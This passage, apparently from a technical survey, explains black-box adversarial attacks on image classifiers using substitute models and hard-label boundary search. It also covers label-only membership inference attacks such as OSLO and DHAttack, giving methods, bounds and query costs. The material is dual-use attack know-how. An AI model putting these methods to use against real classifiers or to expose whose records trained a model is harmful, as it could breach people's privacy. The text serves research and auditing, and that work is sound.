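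One attack uses substitutes with different architectures as well as substitutes that share an architecture but have different weights. For each substitute, it looks for the small extra change that would do most to undo the attack, then adjusts the perturbation to work despite those changes. In experiments on ImageNet-style images and CIFAR-10, the attack had higher success rates than 23 earlier attacks. Both the diversity of the substitutes and the perturbation's robustness to small changes (flatness) contributed.

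The simplest version of their bound concerns an attack's average loss, scaled from 0 to 1, where higher means less successful. Let $R_S$ be the average over the population of networks from which the substitutes come and $R_T$ the average over possible targets. Then

$$R_T\le R_S+\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the two averages for any perturbation that works well on the substitutes. If the loss is 1 when an attack fails and 0 when it succeeds, an attack that fails on 5% of substitutes fails on at most 25% of targets when $\Delta=0.20$. Diversity is meant to reduce $\Delta$ by making the substitutes more representative of the targets. But nobody can calculate $\Delta$ for a hidden target, so the inequality explains why diversity should help without showing how much.

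An attacker also has only a limited number $K$ of substitutes from which to estimate $R_S$. The full bound therefore adds a term for sampling error, which is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac d2\ln\!\big(1+\gamma^2/\rho^2\big)}{2(K-1)}},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values, $\gamma$ the L-infinity limit on the perturbation and $\rho$ the L2 radius within which the attack must keep working. For a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, ten substitutes and $\rho=\gamma$, this term is about 54, although the loss never exceeds 1. It falls below 1 only with some 26,000 substitutes. A larger $\rho$ makes the term smaller, but then the attack must also work over a larger region. The case for diverse, flat attacks therefore rests on the experiments more than on the guarantee.

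Adding more substitutes does not always help. Zhang and colleagues found that combining a good substitute with several networks whose weights are close to its own could make transfer worse.

### Better directions and worse distances

The training methods that improve the direction of a perturbation may make the substitute's own distance less useful. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a mean L2 distance more than four times that of their ordinary one. Mild adversarial training also increases the distance, but the effect should be smaller. Jacobian regularisation probably increases it too, because it shrinks the gradient of the log-margin, and a smaller gradient means a larger first-order distance for the same log-margin. Zhang and colleagues measured success rates, so their results don't show how much the distances changed.

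Suppose an ordinary target has a flat boundary at a distance of 0.5. For each of two substitutes, the table lists the cosine between the substitute's final perturbation and the target's gradient. The transfer distance is 0.5 divided by that cosine.

| | Ordinary substitute | Mildly robust substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute's own distance | 0.45 | 1.20 |
| Cosine | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Transfer distance | 2.50 | 1.25 |

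The robust substitute is better for an attacker, because its perturbation reaches the target's boundary at half the length that the ordinary substitute's perturbation needs. The ordinary substitute gives a better estimate of the target's boundary distance, because the distance to its own boundary is off by only 10%, while the distance to the robust substitute's boundary is more than twice the true value.

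Methods that look for a flat region around the perturbed image create a similar problem. If the substitute misclassifies every point within an L2 distance $\rho$ of the perturbed image $\hat x$, the boundary must be at least $\rho$ away from $\hat x$. A straight line from the original image $x$ to $\hat x$ therefore crosses the boundary at least $\rho$ before its end, so

$$D(S,x)\le\|\hat x-x\|-\rho.$$

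A perturbation of length 0.8 with $\rho=0.2$ is at least 0.2 longer than the substitute's boundary distance. Requiring one perturbation to fool every model in an ensemble also makes it longer. If three substitutes have boundary distances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, any perturbation that fools all three must be at least 0.9 long.

To estimate the target's distance, it is better to train the substitute as the target was probably trained and to measure each substitute separately. If the target was adversarially trained, a substitute trained normally will tend to give distances that are too small. Tramèr and colleagues found that the mean gap between the two models' boundaries nearly doubled when only the target was adversarially trained.

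A mismatch in robustness might harm the ranking less. If adversarial training multiplied every image's distance by four, the order would stay the same and one correction factor would fix all the values. The averages don't show whether this happens. Training could move the boundary much further from some images than from others, which would also change the order.

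## Correcting the estimate with held-out models and queries

Other models can reveal part of a substitute's error without any queries to the target, and a few queries can reveal more.

### Stopping on a held-out model

In *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022) tried to find the smallest perturbation of each image that would still fool an unseen target. Their geometry-aware method splits the attacker's models into two groups, one used to compute gradients and the other held out to test whether the perturbation is large enough. Given a maximum L-infinity perturbation size $\varepsilon$, a number of steps $K$ and a threshold $\eta$, the method works as follows.

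1. Set the size limit to $\varepsilon_k=k\varepsilon/K$, starting with $k=1$.
2. Run a gradient attack on the first group within this limit, starting from the previous step's perturbation.
3. Compute the held-out models' combined probability for the correct class. If it is below $\eta$, stop. Otherwise, raise $k$ by one and repeat.

Their experiments used $K = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 20$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, so the limits were 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Suppose the held-out probability falls to 0.93, 0.41, 0.06 and 0.004 over the first four steps. A threshold of 0.1 stops the search at 12, and a threshold of 0.01 stops it at 16.

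A low threshold adds a safety margin. With two classes, a probability of 0.01 means a log-margin of −4.6, well past the held-out models' boundary, so the threshold plays the same role as a positive $\kappa$ in Carlini and Wagner's search.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the target. They compared it with attacks that use one size limit for every image and scored each success by the inverse of its size limit. The sizes below, on the 0 to 255 scale, are the inverses of the average scores for successful images.

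| Techniques in the gradient attack | Success, one limit | Success, held-out stopping | Size, one limit | Size, held-out stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing | 61.1% | 69.4% | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| Resizing and smoothed gradients | 57.3% | 67.9% | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Resizing, smoothing and momentum | 63.9% | 69.4% | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Resizing, smoothing and mixing in other images | 68.1% | 82.5% | 8.0 | 7.7 |

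Held-out stopping fooled the target more often with smaller perturbations, which is also indirect evidence for the ranking claim. Randomly assigned limits could not, on average, beat the best single limit on this score, so the held-out models probably respond to individual images somewhat as the target does.

The comparison makes the method look better than it should, because Liu and colleagues chose the threshold by querying the target, and the best value changed with the choice of held-out models. However, with a threshold of 0.01, they also came first out of 1,559 teams in a 2021 competition that gave no access to the targets. The judges also scored image quality.

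A held-out model too similar to those supplying the gradients would stop the search too early. Liu and colleagues therefore measure how often perturbations transfer between each pair of models they own. They then choose the split with the least transfer within each group and from the gradient group to the held-out group. Their measure of this transfer had an average correlation of −0.82 with the final score across six tests. The best of three splits they examined closely used three convolutional networks for gradients and held out two vision transformers and a ResNeXt. It scored 11.6%, against 8.2% with the groups swapped.

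The result is a coarse distance estimate because a single step of 4/255 exceeds the average L-infinity distance that Crawford and colleagues found for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Smaller steps would give a finer estimate but require more computation.

Held-out models also cannot correct an error that all the available models share. When Liu and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 on perturbations from the momentum attack, its accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 78.7%. None of their own six models was adversarially trained, and all six evidently greatly underestimated the distance to its boundary.

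A few queries to the target can show which substitute models to rely on. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) perturb an image to fool a weighted set of substitutes. They then raise and lower one substitute's weight, query the target with both resulting images, and keep the weights that bring the target's scores closer to an error. With 20 substitutes, this fooled the target on over 99% of images in one or two queries on average. The perturbation's maximum size stays fixed, so the method corrects its direction without measuring the distance to the boundary.

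### Measuring along the substitute's direction

About ten queries are enough to measure the transfer distance, the target's distance along the substitute's direction.

Suppose the substitute's own distance is 0.5 and the transfer distance, still unknown, is 1.37. The search first doubles the length until the target's prediction changes. It is unchanged at 0.5 and 1.0 but different at 2.0, so the boundary lies between 1.0 and 2.0. Binary search then tests the midpoint repeatedly:

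| Query | Length tested | Prediction | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | changed | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | unchanged | 1.25 to 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.375 | changed | 1.25 to 1.375 |
| 7 | 1.313 | unchanged | 1.313 to 1.375 |
| 8 | 1.344 | unchanged | 1.344 to 1.375 |
| 9 | 1.359 | unchanged | 1.359 to 1.375 |
| 10 | 1.367 | unchanged | 1.367 to 1.375 |

Ten queries locate the boundary to within 0.01. Shrinking an interval of width $w$ to a tolerance $\tau$ takes $\lceil\log_2(w/\tau)\rceil$ queries, so a tolerance ten times finer needs only three or four more. At Google's old limit of 1,800 requests a minute, measuring 10,000 images would take under an hour with ten queries each, compared with eleven weeks with 20,000 each.

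The target misclassifies the image at 1.375 along the ray, so the image's boundary distance is at most 1.375, even if the ray crosses the boundary several times. The other end of the interval, 1.367, is not a lower bound. If the boundary is flat and the alignment is 0.25, the true distance is only about 0.34.

With several substitutes, one can measure the distance along each one's direction and keep the shortest. If the first distance is 1.375, a single query at that length along the next direction shows whether a full search there is worthwhile. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen et al., 2026) similarly screens candidate directions with one query each before measuring any distance.

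A sample of measured images can also help correct the estimates for the rest. In the example, the transfer distance is about 2.7 times the substitute's distance. If that ratio is typical, one can estimate the other images' transfer distances by multiplying their substitute distances by 2.7. These estimates would still tend to overstate the boundary distance, and they keep any errors in the substitute's ranking of the images.

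### How Prior-OPT improves the direction

To get closer to the true boundary distance, the search has to change direction. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, use a substitute to suggest how. Their method, Prior-OPT, needs only labels from the target. Let $\theta$ be a vector pointing along the current ray and

$$g_T(\theta)=D_{\theta/\|\theta\|}(T,x)$$

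the target's directional distance along it. The aim is to minimise $g_T(\theta)$, whose smallest value over all rays is the boundary distance. The gradient $\nabla g_T$ would show which way to turn the ray, but nobody can compute it without the target's weights. The substitute's gradient, $\nabla g_S$, serves as a first guess.

Finding $g_S$ takes a binary search, which one cannot differentiate directly. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem with the substitute's logit margin at distance $\lambda$ along the ray:

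$$h(\theta,\lambda)=m_S\!\left(x+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right).$$

At $\lambda=g_S(\theta)$ the ray meets the substitute's boundary, so $h$ is zero. If the ray turns slightly, $\lambda$ must change to keep $h$ at zero. By the implicit function theorem,

$$\nabla g_S(\theta)=-\frac{\nabla_\theta h(\theta,\lambda)}{\partial h/\partial\lambda}.$$

The margin is falling as the ray crosses the boundary, so the denominator is negative and $\nabla g_S$ points the same way as $\nabla_\theta h$. One backward pass through the substitute gives this direction. The formula holds only if the margin is smooth and has a nonzero slope at the crossing.

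The substitute's gradient can point in an entirely wrong direction. In the first section's two-pixel example, suppose a search starts by darkening both pixels equally, which reaches the substitute's boundary at 0.505 and the target's at 0.606. The substitute's gradient then points toward darkening the first pixel more and the second less, but the target's shortest path requires the opposite, so a search that followed the gradient would move away from that path.

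Prior-OPT checks the substitute's direction by turning the ray slightly and measuring the target's distance along it. If the ray turns by 0.1 in the direction that lengthens the substitute's distance, the target's distance falls from 0.606 to 0.601, close to its true minimum of 0.6. Because the target's distance falls, the method reverses the substitute's direction.

With thousands of pixels, the search can turn in many more directions, and the direction the substitute provides is usually only partly right. Ma and colleagues therefore combine it with random directions. The best estimate of $\nabla g_T$ from a given set of directions is the projection of $\nabla g_T$ onto the space they span. Calculating this projection exactly would require a separate distance measurement for every direction, so Prior-OPT approximates it. With $s$ substitutes and $q$ directions in total, each round proceeds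 as follows.

1. For each substitute, find where the current ray meets its boundary and compute the gradient there. This takes no queries to the target.
2. Draw $q-s$ random directions, and make all $q$ directions perpendicular to one another and of length 1. Call the substitute directions $p_i$ and the random ones $u_j$.
3. As in Sign-OPT, turn the ray slightly towards each $u_j$ and use one query to see whether the boundary is now nearer or further. Add the random directions together with the corresponding signs, and scale the sum to length 1 to get $v$.
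4. Use binary search to measure the target's distance after a turn of size $\sigma$ towards each $p_i$ and towards $v$. The estimated gradient is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{g_T(\theta+\sigma p_i)-g_T(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p_i+\frac{g_T(\theta+\sigma v)-g_T(\theta)}{\sigma}\,v.$$

5. Turn the ray against this gradient, choosing the size of the turn by a line search, and measure the new distance.

If a binary search takes $k$ queries, the gradient estimate takes $q-s+(s+1)k$. With 200 directions, one substitute and $k=20$, that is 239 queries. Sign-OPT, which uses only random directions and signs, takes 200. Prior-Sign-OPT, a variant that uses fewer queries, also takes 200 because it applies step 3 to the substitute's direction too and skips step 4.

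### Why the weight matters

Prior-Sign-OPT gives the substitute's direction the same weight as each random one. Ma and colleagues calculated how much accuracy this loses. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine between the substitute's direction and $\nabla g_T$, and let $d$ be the number of pixel values. The average absolute cosine between a random direction and $\nabla g_T$ is

$$c_d=\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\Gamma((d+1)/2)\sqrt\pi}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}},$$

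where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With one substitute, the expected alignment between the estimated gradient and the true one is as follows.

- Sign-OPT: $\sqrt q\,c_d$
- Prior-Sign-OPT: $\dfrac{1}{\sqrt q}\left[|\alpha|+(q-1)\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,c_{d-1}\right]$
- Prior-OPT: at least $\sqrt{\alpha^2+(q-1)(1-\alpha^2)\,c_{d-1}^2}$

For a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, $c_d$ is about 0.0021. With 200 directions, the formulas give these values:

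| Substitute's direction alone | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.501 |
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 1 |

At an alignment of 0.1, the substitute's direction is nearly fifty times better than a typical random one, but Prior-Sign-OPT gives it the same weight as each of the 199 random directions. Adding the random directions reduces the alignment from 0.1 to 0.036. Even if the substitute's direction were perfect, the estimate would have an alignment of only 0.071. Prior-OPT instead measures how much weight to give the substitute's direction, which therefore dominates the estimate when it is good and has almost no effect when it is useless.

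The random directions add little to a good substitute in any one round, but without them the search can get stuck. Ma and colleagues tested this by searching for the distance to a chosen wrong class on GC ViT, a vision transformer, with ResNet-50 as the substitute. When the search used only the substitute's direction, the mean L2 distance was 53.7 after 1,000 queries and still 53.4 after 20,000. Prior-OPT, which also uses random directions, reached 12.9.

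### Fixed weights and searches without a substitute

The Biased Boundary Attack, by Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, relies on a fixed weight. It mixes each random sideways direction $\eta$ of the original Boundary Attack with the substitute's gradient, after removing the part of the gradient that points along the line to the original image. If $\eta_S$ is the result, the sideways direction is

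$$(1-w)\,\eta+w\,\eta_S.$$

Brunner and colleagues recommend a larger $w$ when transfer is good and found that values up to 0.5 generally worked well. The random direction and the substitute's gradient both have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, so with $w=0.3$ the mixture has a cosine of about 0.39 with the gradient, whether the gradient is helpful or misleading. A bad substitute usually slows the attack without stopping it, because the random part can still produce useful steps.

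In 2018 tests on Inception-v3, the substitute helped modestly. An attack succeeded if it produced a chosen wrong class at an L2 distance below 25.89. After 15,000 queries, the plain Boundary Attack succeeded on 33% of images, and adding the substitute raised this to 38%. Two other changes helped more. One favours smooth patterns over pixel-by-pixel noise, and the other concentrates changes where the current image differs most from the original. With both changes, the attack succeeded on 80% of images without a substitute and 85% with one. After 10,000 queries, however, the version without the substitute was slightly ahead, at 72% against 69%.

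SQBA, a 2024 attack by Park and colleagues, also combines a substitute model with queries to the target, and it sets the substitute's weight by a rule of thumb. It works only when any wrong class is acceptable, as it is when estimating boundary distance.

*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) avoids substitutes altogether, objecting that the queries used to train one do not themselves produce a single adversarial example. It makes a similar objection to estimating gradients, as HopSkipJump does, because the estimate uses up queries without changing the distance. The objection to training queries doesn't apply to a substitute that is already public.

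SurFree starts from a misclassified point $b$ near the boundary, at distance $d_b$ from the original image $x$. It picks a random plane containing both points and searches along the circle whose diameter is the segment between them. A point on this circle at angle $\phi$ from that segment, as seen from $x$, is $d_b\cos\phi$ from $x$. If the target misclassifies the point at 20 degrees, for example, the distance falls by 6%. SurFree tries several angles on both sides, refines the first successful one by binary search, then picks another plane. If the boundary is straight within the plane, the misclassified point in that plane closest to $x$ lies on the circle, and this search finds it.

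### Distances for a given number of queries

Ma and colleagues compared all these methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The target here is ViT, a vision transformer, and the substitute is either ResNet-50, a convolutional network, or ConViT, another vision transformer. The figures are mean L2 distances.

| Method | Substitute | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 19.39 | 5.64 |
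| SurFree | none | 19.02 | 6.30 |
| Sign-OPT | none | 25.29 | 4.57 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | ResNet-50 | 20.05 | 9.57 |
| | ConViT | 16.15 | 8.60 |
| SQBA | ResNet-50 | 14.00 | 5.20 |
| | ConViT | 9.76 | 4.45 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | ResNet-50 | 27.95 | 4.85 |
| | ConViT | 24.55 | 4.31 |
| Prior-OPT | ResNet-50 | 22.70 | 5.20 |
| | ConViT | 11.71 | 3.75 |

Every figure is an upper bound on the mean boundary distance, so the lowest is the closest to the true mean. With ConViT, SQBA has a lower value than Prior-OPT after 2,000 queries, but Prior-OPT has the lowest value after 10,000.

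The comparison puts the Biased Boundary Attack at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues set $w$ to 0.3 and switched off the other two changes, which had contributed most in Brunner and colleagues' tests. The table therefore shows results for the fixed substitute weight rather than the whole attack.

A closely related substitute is more useful. With ResNet-50 as the substitute for ResNet-101, Prior-OPT reached a distance of 2.16 after 10,000 queries, compared with 4.75 for Sign-OPT and 3.56 for SQBA. Adding two more substitutes lowered Prior-OPT's distance to 1.65, but adding a fourth and a fifth made little difference.

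The starting direction also matters when queries are few. After 1,000 queries on ResNet-101, SQBA had reached a distance of 8.87, while Prior-OPT, starting from a random direction, had reached 18.36. When Ma and colleagues started both methods from a perturbation computed on the substitute, the distances were 6.88 for SQBA and 4.93 for Prior-OPT. Someone with few queries should therefore start from the substitute's finished perturbation rather than use the substitute only to correct a random start.

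### When a poor substitute costs more than it saves

Prior-OPT has to save enough queries to pay for its binary searches. With one substitute, it uses about $2k$ queries that Sign-OPT could spend on more random directions. Each additional random direction raises Sign-OPT's expected squared alignment by $2/(\pi d)$. The substitute is therefore worth using in a given round only if, approximately,

$$\alpha^2>\frac{4k}{\pi d}.$$

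With $k=20$, the break-even alignment is 0.013 for a photograph with 150,528 pixel values and about 0.09 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. This difference may help explain why SQBA and Prior-Sign-OPT, rather than Prior-OPT, did best on CIFAR-10 in Ma and colleagues' tests.

Using ResNet-50 to attack ViT shows how the benefit can run out during a search:

| Queries | Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 |
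|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.12 | 42.84 |
| 2,000 | 25.29 | 22.70 |
| 5,000 | 8.56 | 8.85 |
| 8,000 | 5.48 | 6.02 |
| 10,000 | 4.57 | 5.20 |

The substitute helps for the first 2,000 queries but is a disadvantage by 5,000. The queries used to measure its weight may explain most of the final gap. If measuring it takes a sixth of the queries, Prior-OPT has about 8,400 left, and Sign-OPT's distance after 8,400 queries would be about 5.3.

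But Prior-Sign-OPT, which needs no extra queries, also finished behind Sign-OPT, at 4.85. According to the formula, a useless substitute should reduce Prior-Sign-OPT's alignment by only half a percent. The early turns may have led it towards a worse local minimum, which the formula cannot account for because it covers only a single gradient estimate.

How much a substitute helps can also depend on the norm. After 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT with both ResNet-50 and ConViT as substitutes did worse than Sign-OPT on two vision transformers, finding larger L-infinity distances on ViT (0.106 against 0.064) and GC ViT (0.122 against 0.098). Prior-Sign-OPT with the same substitutes reached 0.065 on ViT and 0.079 on GC ViT.

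Even a substitute very different from the target can help when the direct search does poorly. Ma and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, after turning it into a classifier for the ImageNet classes. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT's mean L2 distance was still 35.7. Prior-OPT reached 18.2 with ResNet-50 as a substitute and 5.7 with five substitutes.

Architecture alone is therefore not enough to decide whether a substitute is worth using. One can test this by running the search on a few images with and without the substitute, using the same norm and the full query budget. A shorter trial could be misleading, since ResNet-50 looked helpful against ViT for the first 2,000 queries. The trial need not waste queries, because one can keep the shorter of the two distances for each image.

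## Detecting training-set members from boundary distance

A difference between the substitute's boundary distance and the target's is usually an error to correct, but it can also be evidence about the target's training data. Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained on cancer patients' data, where showing that someone's record was in the training set reveals that the person has cancer. Auditors can use the same methods to measure how much a model reveals about its training data.

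### Why training examples lie further from the boundary

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling after a network classifies an example correctly. With two classes, the loss at a log-margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which falls from 0.127 at $m=2$ to 0.007 at $m=5$. Training therefore keeps raising the log-margins of the training examples, and a larger log-margin usually means a larger boundary distance. It raises a new image's log-margin only through what that image has in common with the training images. The difference in boundary distance between training images and new ones is greatest when the network overfits, meaning that it does much better on its training data than on new data.

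For logistic regression, the first-order distance formula is exact, so within one model the distance depends only on the probability of the predicted class. Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out that an attacker who uses labels to measure the distance therefore learns as much as one who sees the probability. They expect this to hold approximately for deep networks, which are often close to linear near the data.

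Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, used HopSkipJump to compare boundary distances for training images and other images. On one heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 network, the mean L2 distance was 1.08 for training images and 0.11 for other images. The gap is often much smaller. Li and Zhang also estimated lower bounds on the distance for 24 networks trained on four datasets. The average bound was higher for training images on 23 of them, but on one CIFAR-10 network the two averages were 0.1036 and 0.1032.

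### Why average accuracy misleads

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that an attack flags as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Requiring a larger distance before flagging a record lowers both. Recent studies therefore fix the FPR at a low value, such as 1% or 0.1%, and compare the TPRs. According to *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), Carlini and colleagues proposed this measure in 2022 because an attack that reliably exposes a few people is more valuable than one that is slightly better than guessing for everyone.

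If a share $\pi$ of the candidate records are members, the probability that a flagged record is a member, called the precision, is

$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Two invented attacks show how misleading accuracy can be:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 60% | 2% |
| FPR | 40% | 0.01% |
| Accuracy, half the records members | 60% | 51% |
| Precision, half the records members | 60% | 99.5% |
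| Precision, one record in 100 a member | 1.5% | 67% |

Attack A is more accurate, but none of its predictions about individual records is reliable. AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, can be high in the same situation. An average difference can support a claim about a whole dataset, as in the ownership test Dataset Inference, but not a claim about one person.

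The simplest label-only attack flags every record that the target classifies correctly. On equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(\text{training accuracy}-\text{test accuracy}).$$

For a network with 100% training accuracy and 75.6% test accuracy, this gives 62.2%, but the attack also flags 75.6% of non-members.

### One threshold for every input

Choquette-Choo and colleagues measure each image's distance with HopSkipJump and flag the image as a member if the distance exceeds a threshold $\tau$. An image that the target already misclassifies gets a distance of zero. To choose $\tau$, they train a shadow model, a substitute whose training set they know, and find the threshold that best separates its training images from other images. Li and Zhang independently developed a similar attack that needs no shadow model. They measure the distances of images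 made of random pixels, which are certainly not members, and use a percentile of those distances as the threshold.

On CIFAR-10, the boundary-distance attack by Choquette-Choo and colleagues matched an attack with access to every probability, using about 2,500 queries per image. On CIFAR-100, the boundary-distance attack was 88.0% accurate and the other attack was 88.1% accurate. Flagging every correctly classified image as a training-set member gave 83.5%, so thousands of queries per image added only 4.5 percentage points.

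Boundary-distance attacks detect almost no training-set members at a low false positive rate (FPR). Li and colleagues ran them on three CIFAR-10 networks with up to 21,000 queries per image. At an FPR of 0.1%, the true positive rate never exceeded 0.19%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The *Chameleon* paper, which introduces an attack that increases leakage by planting altered records in the training data, also describes existing label-only attacks as ineffective.

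A single distance threshold can fail to separate members from non-members, mainly because some images are easy for every model. Suppose a clear photograph of a ship lies 0.90 from the boundary of any network not trained on it, while an unusual photograph of a dog lies only 0.30 away. Training the target on the dog but not the ship increases the dog's distance to 0.55. A threshold of 0.6 then flags only the ship as a member, and any threshold low enough to flag the dog also flags the ship.

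Boundary distances can differ greatly between images, as in Crawford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements. Li and colleagues found that the distances of members and non-members overlap heavily, because non-members with easily learned features also lie far from the boundary.

### OSLO: testing a predicted distance with one query

*OSLO* (Peng, Roh and colleagues, 2024) sets a separate threshold for each image, based on how large a change would flip the target's prediction if the target had not trained on that image. The attacker cannot retrain the target to measure this, so *OSLO* instead measures how large a change flips the predictions of substitute models that never trained on the image.

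1. Train substitutes with several architectures on data from the same distribution as the target's training data, leaving out the images to be tested. Use some of them to compute gradients and hold out the rest.
2. Enlarge the perturbation in small steps, as in Liu and colleagues' geometry-aware method, until the held-out models' probability for the correct class falls below a threshold $\tau$.
3. Send the perturbed image to the target. If the target still predicts the correct class, conclude that the image is a member. If not, the evidence is too weak to call it one.

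Let $u$ be the direction of the finished perturbation and $L(x)$ its length. If the target's prediction changes only once along that direction, the query tests whether

$$D_u(T,x)>L(x).$$

One label answers this question, whereas measuring $D_u(T,x)$ would take about ten queries and finding the boundary distance would take thousands.

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Peng and colleagues trained the target on 25,000 images and the substitutes on another 25,000. They used three architectures to compute gradients and three others as held-out models, and none of the six was the target's architecture. For CIFAR-100, they trained five copies of each held-out architecture, making 18 substitutes in all. They increased the perturbation in L-infinity steps of 1/255, up to 80/255, and tested 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

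With a ResNet18 target on CIFAR-100, the results were these:

| | OSLO | Best other label-only attack |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at 1% FPR | 18.9% | 2.7% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 6.7% | 0.3% |

At an FPR of 1%, OSLO identified 189 of the 1,000 members and wrongly flagged 10 non-members. The second row is much less certain, because an FPR of 0.1% is only one of the 1,000 non-members. One false alarm in 1,000 is consistent with a true FPR as high as about 0.56%.

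On CIFAR-10, OSLO reached a precision of 96.2% while finding 5% of the members. The highest precision was 64.5% for a search with HopSkipJump and 71.4% for QEBA, another label-only search. Each search used about 6,000 queries per image. OSLO trains substitute models instead of making these queries. Each substitute took at most 1.9 hours to train on one graphics card, so 18 took at most about 34 hours, regardless of how many images the attacker then tests. Unlike the two searches, OSLO also needs suitable training data.

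### How good the substitutes' predictions are

Peng and colleagues compared several rules for when to stop enlarging the perturbation. These results are for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10:

| Stop when the held-out models' | Members flagged | Non-members flagged |
|---|---|---|
| predicted class changes | 61.0% | 30.8% |
| probability for the correct class is below 0.1 | 13.1% | 3.0% |
| probability for the correct class is below 0.01 | 7.8% | 0.9% |
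| probability for the correct class is below 0.001 | 5.0% | 0.2% |

The top row also directly tests how well a distance transfers from the substitutes to the target. A perturbation just long enough to flip the held-out models failed to flip the target for 30.8% of non-members. Since the target classified 82.6% of test images correctly, the substitutes predicted too short a distance along that direction for roughly 37% of the correctly classified images. The lower thresholds add a safety margin that removes most of these false alarms but also misses most members.

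The held-out models account for much of OSLO's advantage. When Peng and colleagues removed them and gave every image the same perturbation size limit, a limit of 8/255 flagged 20.1% of members and 13% of non-members, while 16/255 flagged 2.3% and 1.4%. With held-out models, a threshold of 0.01 found over three times as many members as the 16/255 limit, with fewer false alarms. The choice among six gradient attacks for producing the perturbation made little difference, and sending the target several perturbed versions of an image helped little.

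A simple model shows how accurate the predictions have to be. Let $b$ be the distance an image would have on the target if it were not a member, and $\hat b$ the distance the substitutes predict. Suppose both have standard deviation $s$ across images and correlation $\rho$. Subtracting the prediction leaves a variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(b-\hat b)=2s^2(1-\rho).$$

This variance is smaller than the original, $s^2$, only if $\rho>0.5$. For example, suppose $s=0.21$, training moves the boundary 0.20 further from each member, and the distances are normally distributed. At an FPR of 1%, a single threshold on the raw distance finds 8.5% of members. Subtracting a prediction raises this to 42% if $\rho=0.9$, but lowers it to 6% if $\rho=0.2$.

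OSLO's advantage over a single threshold therefore suggests that images farther from the substitutes' boundaries also tend to be farther from the target's. This supports the ranking claim, but Peng and colleagues did not compute the correlation between these distances and tested only the substitutes' direction.

### When the substitutes differ from the target

Training the substitutes and targets with different optimisers did little to weaken the detection of training-set members. Peng and colleagues trained the substitutes with Adam and the CIFAR-10 targets with stochastic gradient descent, at two learning rates. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate was 10.0% at one learning rate and 9.2% at the other.

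The attack became useless when only the target was adversarially trained. With the lowest threshold, OSLO flagged 95.6% of members but also 52.7% of non-members. Perturbations sized for ordinary networks are too small to change such a target's prediction, whether or not the image is a member. When Peng and colleagues adversarially trained the substitutes too, the attack flagged 15.7% of members and 0.7% of non-members. An attacker with a few known non-member images could notice the mismatch between substitutes and target, because too many of the perturbations to those images would also fail to change the target's prediction.

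The substitutes' data must also resemble the target's. An image may be easier to classify for a network trained on similar photographs than for one trained on others, and OSLO would wrongly treat this difference as a sign of membership. Peng and colleagues list the need for data from the same distribution as a limitation and suggest that synthetic data could help.

### Later attacks

*You Only Query Once*, published earlier in 2024 than OSLO, also needs only one query. It crafts an image that substitutes trained with the candidate record classify differently from substitutes trained without it. But it offers no way to adjust the FPR, so Peng and colleagues left it out of their comparison. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, its TPR was 0.17% to 0.18% at an FPR of 0.1%.

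Li and colleagues' own attack, DHAttack, also compares each image with a prediction from substitutes. It moves the image towards an all-white image in equal steps, usually 30, and records the step $d$ at which the target's prediction changes. It does the same on 256 substitutes that never trained on the image. If their mean is $\mu$ and their standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

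where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the substitutes change their prediction after 12 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the target changes after 18. The score is 0.98. An image with a mean of 24 that also takes 24 steps on the target scores only 0.5, although its distance is larger. The direction towards white need not be anywhere near the shortest path to the boundary, since the attack uses the same direction on every model.

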